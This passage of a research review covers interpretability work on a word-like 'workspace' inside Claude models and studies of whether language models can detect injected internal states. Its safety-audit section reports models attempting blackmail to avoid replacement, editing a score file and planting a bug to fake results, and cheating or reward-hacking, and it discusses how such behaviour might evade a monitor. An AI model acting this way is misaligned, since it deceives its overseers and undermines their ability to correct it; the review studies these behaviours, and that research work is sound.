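The researchers found a similar division for line lengths, which Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks with a dedicated circuit. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue text with a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model can use a count without making it available for report, which resembles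 blindsight.

To see what else depends on the J-space, researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice exam questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

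Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", but it isn't obvious in advance which tasks these are. For example, translation suffered but exam questions didn't. They suggest that automatic processing in a model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. It would then be true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space, so the Spanish and line-length experiments are more convincing evidence, because they use the same information in automatic and non-automatic tasks.

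Removing J-space contents also changed how the models described experience. When Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models were asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, their writing became detached and mechanical. Their descriptions of a person waiting by the phone for bad news changed in the same way, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general. The change doesn't show that the models had been reporting experiences of their own.

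### Whose thoughts are they?

The J-space exists before post-training, but post-training changes whose perspective it reflects. In one prompt, similar to those in the emotion study, a user says they feel better after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol. As the post-trained model processed this message, its J-space contained "dangerous" and "WARNING". Before post-training, the model's J-space contained "pain" and "feels" instead. In similar cases, the model before post-training tended to represent the Assistant's reaction only once the Assistant's turn began.

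The post-trained model also showed signs of monitoring the Assistant. When the researchers wrote the start of a reply that chose an option Claude had earlier rejected, such as low food costs over animal welfare, the word "BUT" became prominent in the J-space, even though the model went on to defend the choice in 88% of cases. After an instruction not to think about something, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% before post-training. Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that failing to suppress the thought causes this, so it may be a response to the instruction alone rather than annoyance at failing.

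This is better evidence of ownership than the emotion vectors, because those represented the Assistant's emotions in much the same way as anyone else's. But it is evidence about the Assistant, not the underlying network.

### Reading the J-space in safety audits

In the blackmail scenario, before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything, the J-lens showed "leverage" as the model read about the affair and "survival" as it read about its replacement. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the vectors for these two words and others related to evaluation awareness. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The researchers compared these runs only with unaltered ones, so part of the change could come from the disturbance itself rather than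 from removing those particular words.

During the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The word "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values. In another case, it failed to find a bug and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared when it changed course, and then "fake" appeared before it had written anything fake.

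A list of words has no grammar, however, so an auditor has to work out from the context whether a word like "fake" refers to something the model suspects or something it plans to do. When Opus 4.5 read invented search results, "fake" and "injection" apparently meant that it suspected an attempt to manipulate it, but when Opus 4.6 planted a bug, "fake" apparently described its own plan.

Even on ordinary prompts, the J-lens also showed traces of bad training. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the J-lens readout at the start of answers to routine requests included "secretly" and "fraud", while a normal model showed almost nothing similar. These words already appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they might partly reflect what it had read. In the model trained to exploit reward models, the J-lens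 showed "reward" and "bias" even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but the logit lens showed neither word.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditor, which had to check 18 claims about six transcripts. On four of the six, it did about as well as an auditor using a natural language autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown signs that Opus 4.6 took a user to be Russian before the message mentioned vodka, but the J-lens auditor found none. The correct answers were based on the autoencoder's findings, so the J-lens auditor could be marked wrong where the autoencoder was mistaken.

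Two gaps limit the J-lens's use as a monitor. It has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Versions for longer words and phrases exist, but they have problems of their own. More seriously, a model's bad behaviour might become so well practised that it is automatic and no longer passes through the J-space.

### Training a model to reflect

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this prediction on Haiku 4.5:

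1. They took 10,000 tasks from its training environments and stopped the model partway through each.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. The model wrote a reflection with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce only the reflection.

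After the training, the average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on transcripts where an agent had planted a bug and then had to report on its work, and from 0.38 to 0.05 in role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. The scores fell even though the training never rewarded honest behaviour in the tasks and nobody asked the model to reflect during the tests.

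Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active in the J-space. When the researchers removed the vectors for these words, dishonesty about the planted bug returned to 0.22, while the original model's score didn't change. In the role-plays, dishonesty rose only to 0.23, and removing the vectors also made the original model more deceptive.

The first result is strong evidence that the new J-space contents contribute to the improvement, but the workspace account may not be the only one that predicts it. On the persona selection model, training the Assistant to write thoughtful remarks about honesty would also make it a more honest character. Training the model on equally ethical reflections unrelated to the tasks would help separate the two explanations.

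### How close is this to the human workspace?

Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They find some features of the human workspace in Claude but not others.

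| Feature of the human workspace | Dehaene and Naccache's view of Claude |
|---|---|
| Its contents can be reported | Present |
| Many processes can use the same content | Present |
| Deliberate reasoning needs it and routine processing doesn't | Present |
| It holds very little at once | Partly shown |
| Content enters suddenly, all or nothing | Partly shown |
| It monitors the system's own states | Early signs |
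| Its activity sustains itself | Largely absent |
| It belongs to a body and draws on lasting memories of events | Absent |

They asked for several of the tests that Gurnee and colleagues later ran. One looked for ignition, the sudden jump in brain activity when a person becomes aware of something. The researchers blended the input for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". Early layers reflected the blend, but from about layer 38 the activation usually settled on one country. The part outside the J-space did much the same, slightly later and less sharply. The result therefore looks like a decision made throughout the network, which makes it weaker evidence of a special threshold for entering the J-space.

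Another test came from research on conscious control. The model read about a trip with croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the country visited or a different one. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers hardly affected its ability to name the country visited, but made it about five times as likely to answer "France" when it had to name a different one. The early representation seems to help the model avoid the obvious answer.

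The clearest difference is that the brain's workspace depends on loops that keep activity going, while a transformer passes information through its layers once per token. Dehaene and Naccache accept that successive layers, and text the model writes and reads back, may partly make up for this. They also doubt that Claude has a sense of a continuous self, because conversations don't change its weights.

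Some global workspace theorists think that being conscious of something is the same as having it in the workspace, and they expect the separate puzzle about experience to fade as the mechanisms become clear. Many philosophers disagree. In the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Butlin, Shiller and colleagues consider the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness that this kind of research has produced, but they remain very uncertain whether models have experiences. For example, a workspace might produce experience only in a living brain, or only together with bodily sensations.

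### Does the comparison add anything?

A sceptic could accept all the experiments and still find them unsurprising. A language model is trained to predict words and can only produce words, so it would naturally store intermediate results in a format close to words. Gurnee and colleagues offer much the same explanation. The J-lens also selects vectors for their influence on later text, which Butlin and colleagues point out could explain some of the vectors' unusually broad influence inside the model.

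But a structure is no less real because we can explain why it developed. The selection also doesn't explain all the results. A vector that promotes the word "China" led the model to answer "Beijing" for the capital and "Asia" for the continent, when it could easily have made the model answer "China" to everything. It also wasn't obvious that the much larger non-J-space part of a concept would matter so little for the answer.

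The sceptic also complains that the neuroscience adds nothing, since one could describe the J-space without mentioning consciousness, as a set of word-like directions that many later computations use. Dehaene and Naccache reply that the theory helped the researchers decide what to look for. The avoidance experiment supports them, since it came directly from human research and revealed a difference between early and late layers. But earlier interpretability studies had already found unspoken intermediate answers and sharp boundaries between concepts in the middle layers. The theory has been more useful for suggesting experiments than for describing their results.

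Butlin and colleagues clarify the disagreement by separating three claims. The first is that some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning, which they consider well supported. The second is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. There is some evidence for this. For instance, a small group of attention heads carries J-space content between tokens, and disabling them disrupts the J-space while changing the predicted next token only 5% of the time. But nobody yet knows what determines which content enters. The third claim is that the stream connects separate specialised modules, as in the original theory. The experiments don't show that Claude has such modules. "Workspace" is a reasonable name if it means the first claim and perhaps the second.

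### Open models

Nearly all the numbers above come from Claude models, which outside researchers can't inspect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) suggests that a workspace may be a general solution for intelligent systems, but two cases, human brains and one company's models, are little evidence for that.

Anthropic has released code for the J-lens and an interactive demonstration on open models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently reproduced some of the findings on an open model for the invited commentary, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a separate small reproduction. The J-lens doesn't always work on open models, as with the Qwen model trained to mark tests. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a weaker workspace or none at all, or when in pretraining it first appears. Other groups could find out using open models with published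 training checkpoints.

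## Whether models can detect their own internal states

When asked how it wrote a story, a chatbot will usually describe a plausible process. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, examined one such answer and concluded that it wasn't valid introspection. Models are trained on many people's descriptions of their own thinking, so they can produce a similar description without drawing on their own internal states. An invented account can look just like an accurate one, and further questions only produce more text that may also be invented.

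To tell them apart, a researcher has to know what is in the model's activations and compare that with the model's report. In concept injection, the researcher adds the vector for a known concept to the activations and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. The prompt is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't tell from the prompt whether a concept was injected.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method on nine Claude models. He counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four conditions:

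1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is right, but only because training taught it to say so.
3. This dependence is internal. A model that has written about bread for three paragraphs can tell from its own text that it is preoccupied with bread.
4. The model represents the state as a state before describing it. If steering makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have followed an impulse to say the word.

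Comșa and Shanahan use a looser definition, which includes a case where a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Lindsey excludes whatever a model could learn by reading its own output, because an outsider could learn that too. He has no direct test of the fourth condition, but it helps to ask the model whether there is an injected thought at all, because an impulse to say "bread" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

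### Four experiments on Claude

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. Lindsey made vectors for 50 words and counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before naming the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported a thought.

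The same vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept, Lindsey also invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The success rate hardly changed, at 18%. But when he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

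The second experiment tested whether models confuse a thought with something they have read. Lindsey injected an unrelated word while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance. He doesn't find this very surprising, since attention heads could retrieve the text from early layers and the injected concept from later ones.

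The third experiment is more interesting because its prompts don't mention thoughts. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence, wrote "bread" as the model's answer himself, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said it was an accident. When he injected "bread" into the activations from before the answer, the model often accepted the word as its own. Injecting it after the answer didn't have this effect, so the model seems to compare the word with a stored record of what it was about to say.

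When the model accepted "bread" as the word it had intended, that claim depended on an earlier internal state, but the model made up its reason why the word had come to mind. Injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the network and had no effect here at the layer that worked best in the earlier experiments. Claude probably has several narrow mechanisms for this kind of task rather than one general ability to inspect itself.

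The fourth experiment tested whether models can control their internal states. Lindsey told models to think about aquariums, or not to, while they copied an unrelated sentence. The concept was more active when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to, but in both cases it was above its normal level, if only slightly in the second. Promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well as an instruction. Gurnee and colleagues later found a similar pattern in the J-space, though just mentioning a concept had much of the same effect there. Lindsey notes that this kind of control may not require introspection.

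### How a denial becomes a detection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection in Gemma 3 27B. With injections at layer 37 of 62, the model detected about 39% of 500 concepts and reported no thoughts when there were none. The process is roughly as follows:

1. In the layers just after the injection, the added vector activates many "evidence carrier" features. Some fit the concept, such as geology features for "granite", while others respond to things like interjections.
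2. The evidence carriers suppress "gate" features in later layers. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "No".
3. If the gates become weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and no small group of them is essential. A typical gate is most active when nothing unusual is happening and becomes less active whether the researchers add a vector or subtract it.

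To test this account, Macar and colleagues kept the injection in place but returned the gates to their normal activity, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into normal ones, the model reported nonexistent thoughts up to 25.1% of the time. Suppressing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity.

Identifying the concept depends mostly on other components. When the researchers began the answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time. When they returned the gates to their normal activity, it still did so 46.2% of the time.

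Post-training strongly affects detection. The table shows results for three versions of Gemma. The injection was weaker than above for the two post-trained versions.

| Gemma 3 27B | Reports a thought after an injection | Reports a thought without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, with the refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

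The base model claims to detect thoughts about equally often with and without an injection, and its gates respond much less clearly. Macar and colleagues also tested OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training. The ability to detect injected thoughts first appeared with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the better answers alone didn't produce it.

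Ablating the refusal direction, which makes a model decline requests, raised detection by 53 percentage points, perhaps because models that learn to refuse also learn to deny having internal states. A single vector, trained on 400 concepts and added to the model's activations on every prompt, raised detection by 75 points on 100 other concepts without adding any false reports. The vector seems mainly to make the model more assertive, so Gemma probably registers many injections that it normally denies.

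Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, labelled ten words in a prompt and injected a concept at one of them or at none. Instead of answering yes or no, the model had to give the label of the word or say "none". Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. Averaged over several sets of labels, Qwen3 4B found the right position in 54% of injected trials, Llama 3.1 8B in 44% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. The 100 concepts used were drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in a preliminary test, so accuracy would probably be lower for a random selection. Llama also often named a position when the researchers hadn't injected anything.

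In all three models, a group of 32 attention heads influenced whether the model named a position at all, and one or two heads in a later layer helped determine which one. When the researchers redirected those later heads to a different word, the model most often named that word's position. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head that mattered much for detection in Gemma 3 27B, where detection seemed to depend mainly on the MLPs. The tasks and models differ, so both accounts could be right.

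### Most wrong guesses are "apple"

A model can detect that a concept was injected without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. At the best layers, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%, with no false reports in a small number of control trials. But neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

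When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partly recognised the concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to them, such as "ocean" for "river".

Further experiments support the idea that detecting and naming are separate:

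- Lederman and Mahowald had the model appear to say the concept word just before the question. This helped it name the concept much more than it helped it detect the injection.
- They stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words, as if continued steering gradually pushed the model away from "apple".

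Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a well-known theory of human introspection, according to which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation.

Some of these detections may reflect a bias toward answering yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. At a layer and strength where it did distinguish the two, it still said in 29% of trials that it could feel it had hands, and it agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected actual injections at that setting more often than it made either false claim, so the bias doesn't explain all of its detections.

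### A hidden signal

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect steering, even though it nearly always denies detecting it. They steered the model only during the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking about it, so the model could detect the steering only from what remained in its stored activations.

The probability of "yes" in response to a plain question was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states and summarising Lindsey's findings. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal at about layer 60 of 64, but the last two or three layers mostly suppressed it. A developer who asked only the plain question would conclude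 that the model had not detected the injection.

However, the effect of prompting is hard to interpret. Asking whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked better than describing the injection accurately, and worked best after meaningless filler text. The helpful document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate. Injection also made Qwen more likely to say "yes" to some factual questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, though the largest shift was smaller than the largest on introspection questions.

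The researchers also asked Qwen to choose the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. With the best prompt, the readout from a late layer provided 1.66 bits of information, compared with about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9) for always choosing correctly. It identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

This seems to conflict with the view that detection is blind to content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can leave traces of the concept without the model recognising them as an injected thought. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their results don't rule this out. The concept was also most readable under prompts where detection was no better than chance. This suggests that models can hold information about an injected concept without using it to decide whether there was an injection.

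### Training models to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to report injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The detection rate rose from 0.6% to 85.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 7.9% to 95.5% in Qwen 2.5 32B, but reached only 50% in DeepSeek 7B. Qwen 2.5 7B also named the right concept 71.4% of the time. None of the models reported an injection when there wasn't one.

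After training, Gemma 2 9B could detect vectors produced by other methods, but only when they pointed in directions similar to those of its training vectors. One method produced very different vectors, which the model detected in 1% of trials. So training can make a model accurate about one kind of internal change without teaching it to report internal changes in general.

Detecting an injection didn't help models resist it. On factual questions, steering Gemma towards a wrong answer worked 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after. The original model often produced nonsense under strong steering, whereas the trained one stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. Training also cut Gemma's score on a test of school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%, even without any steering.

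### Introspection or entropy?

*Introspection or entropy?*, an online essay that reports tests of 14 open models, gives a simpler explanation of detection without training. It proposes that an injection increases entropy, the model's uncertainty about what to write next, across its answers in general. Normally the model confidently denies having an injected thought, but when its confidence weakens, it sometimes says "yes". The injection is still active at that point, so the model is also likely to name the injected concept, which the essay calls concept leakage.

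The usual check for a bias towards "yes" is to count "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The essay argues that this can miss a large effect. If g is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and these are the only options, then

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose an injection adds 3 to g, the log-odds of answering "yes". For a question about whether the Earth is flat, g might go from −10 to −7, raising the probability of "yes" from 0.005% to 0.09%. For a question about injected thoughts, g might go from −2 to 1, raising the probability from 12% to 73%. g rises by the same amount in both cases, but only the second change would show up in the answers.

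The essay therefore compares scores directly in three tests:

1. Injecting a concept moved the scores towards "yes" by about the same amount for the question about injected thoughts as for factual questions, on average across models. Individual models differed greatly in both directions.
2. When the prompt asked about a thought of oceans, no model was significantly more likely to say "yes" after an injection of "oceans" than after one of an unrelated concept, such as "masquerades".
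3. If injection causes general uncertainty, it should also weaken a confident "yes", for example to whether the Earth is round. This happened in several models but not all. When the author compared individual questions instead of models, strong preferences for either answer tended to shrink.

The lack of false positives is consistent with this account, because a model without an injection would be confident that it had no injected thought and would answer "no". The account also fits the result for base models. A base model that already answers "yes" about 40% of the time has little confidence in "no", so an injection should change its answers very little. The gates are compatible with the account too, since many of them are active around negative answers to questions of all kinds, and an injection might weaken any "no" by suppressing them. Researchers could test this by checking whether an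 injection also suppresses the gates when the question is about the shape of the Earth.

But general uncertainty can't explain all the results. If it only shrinks the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no", it can make "yes" almost as likely as "no" but never more likely. Yet Macar and colleagues' Gemma detected "trees" 97% of the time. In the middle layers of Lederman and Mahowald's models, injection made "yes" less likely for simple factual questions but much more likely for the question about injected thoughts. The strongest evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, because uncertainty alone wouldn't help a model pick the right word out of ten.

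Concept leakage is a more convincing explanation. A researcher from the *Latent Introspection* team replied to the essay that its experiments kept steering the model while it answered, which makes leakage likely. In the team's own experiment, the model had to choose a concept by its number after the steering had stopped, so a tendency to say the concept word can't explain its success. But leakage probably explains many of the correctly named concepts in experiments like Lindsey's, since Qwen mentioned the concept less often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering early.

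The entropy account therefore probably explains part of the effect, but some models do detect that something has changed. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether this detection is more than noticing something odd. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought in these trials. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

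Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could report that its activations had been altered whenever they exceeded a certain size. The program would be accurate without representing its own states as such. Zou and colleagues count the detection of an internal change as introspective if the report depends on that change internally and doesn't merely translate it into an answer. For people who want to rely on a model's reports, the definition matters less than the practical limit that a detector of unusual activity can't report on states that are normal for the model.

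### What a model's reports are worth

The experiments so far mostly used concepts and settings that made detection likely. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters while they worked on standard benchmark questions. Ferrara altered part of each model's computation and asked the model whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials, the models' answers distinguished real changes from sham ones with a score of 0.5007, where guessing would score 0.5. In two of the models, a probe on the activations correctly detected whether there had been a change 75% of the time in one and 95.8% in the other.

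One result from this study suggests that the way researchers ask the question affects what they find. Qwen 2.5 7B always gave the same answer about whether anything had changed, but it reported less confidence in that answer after a real change. After special training, a model classified all 100 real changes and all 100 sham ones correctly. The information was therefore available in the activations, but without this training, the models' yes-or-no answers didn't reflect it.

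Ferrara found much the same in his later work on pain. He trained a model to name an injected pain state without error, but models that lacked this training reported pain no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where they reported it 2.2 percentage points more often. The absence of a report is therefore little evidence about whether the representation is active.

A model's denial that it has an internal state is weak evidence that the state is absent. Post-training can make "no" the default answer, and the signal can be suppressed before it reaches the output. When a model does report a state, the most reliable part is usually the claim that something has changed. Its description of the change may be a guess, and its explanation may be invented.

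These results are also weak evidence about reports of ordinary states, such as an emotion during a normal conversation. A model never encounters concept injection in training, so detecting an injection doesn't show that it can report why it cheated on a programming test. A model that fails to notice an injection might still know other things about itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they would behave, though this ability doesn't carry over easily between tasks. Lindsey would call this self-modelling, because it concerns a model's tendencies rather than its current state.

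To rely on a model's reports about a particular state, developers need to change that state directly and check that the reports change with it. They also need trials where nothing changes and trials where only the prompt changes. Training could make the reports more accurate, but the evidence from *Steering Awareness* suggests testing them on kinds of change not used in training and checking that the model still refuses harmful requests.
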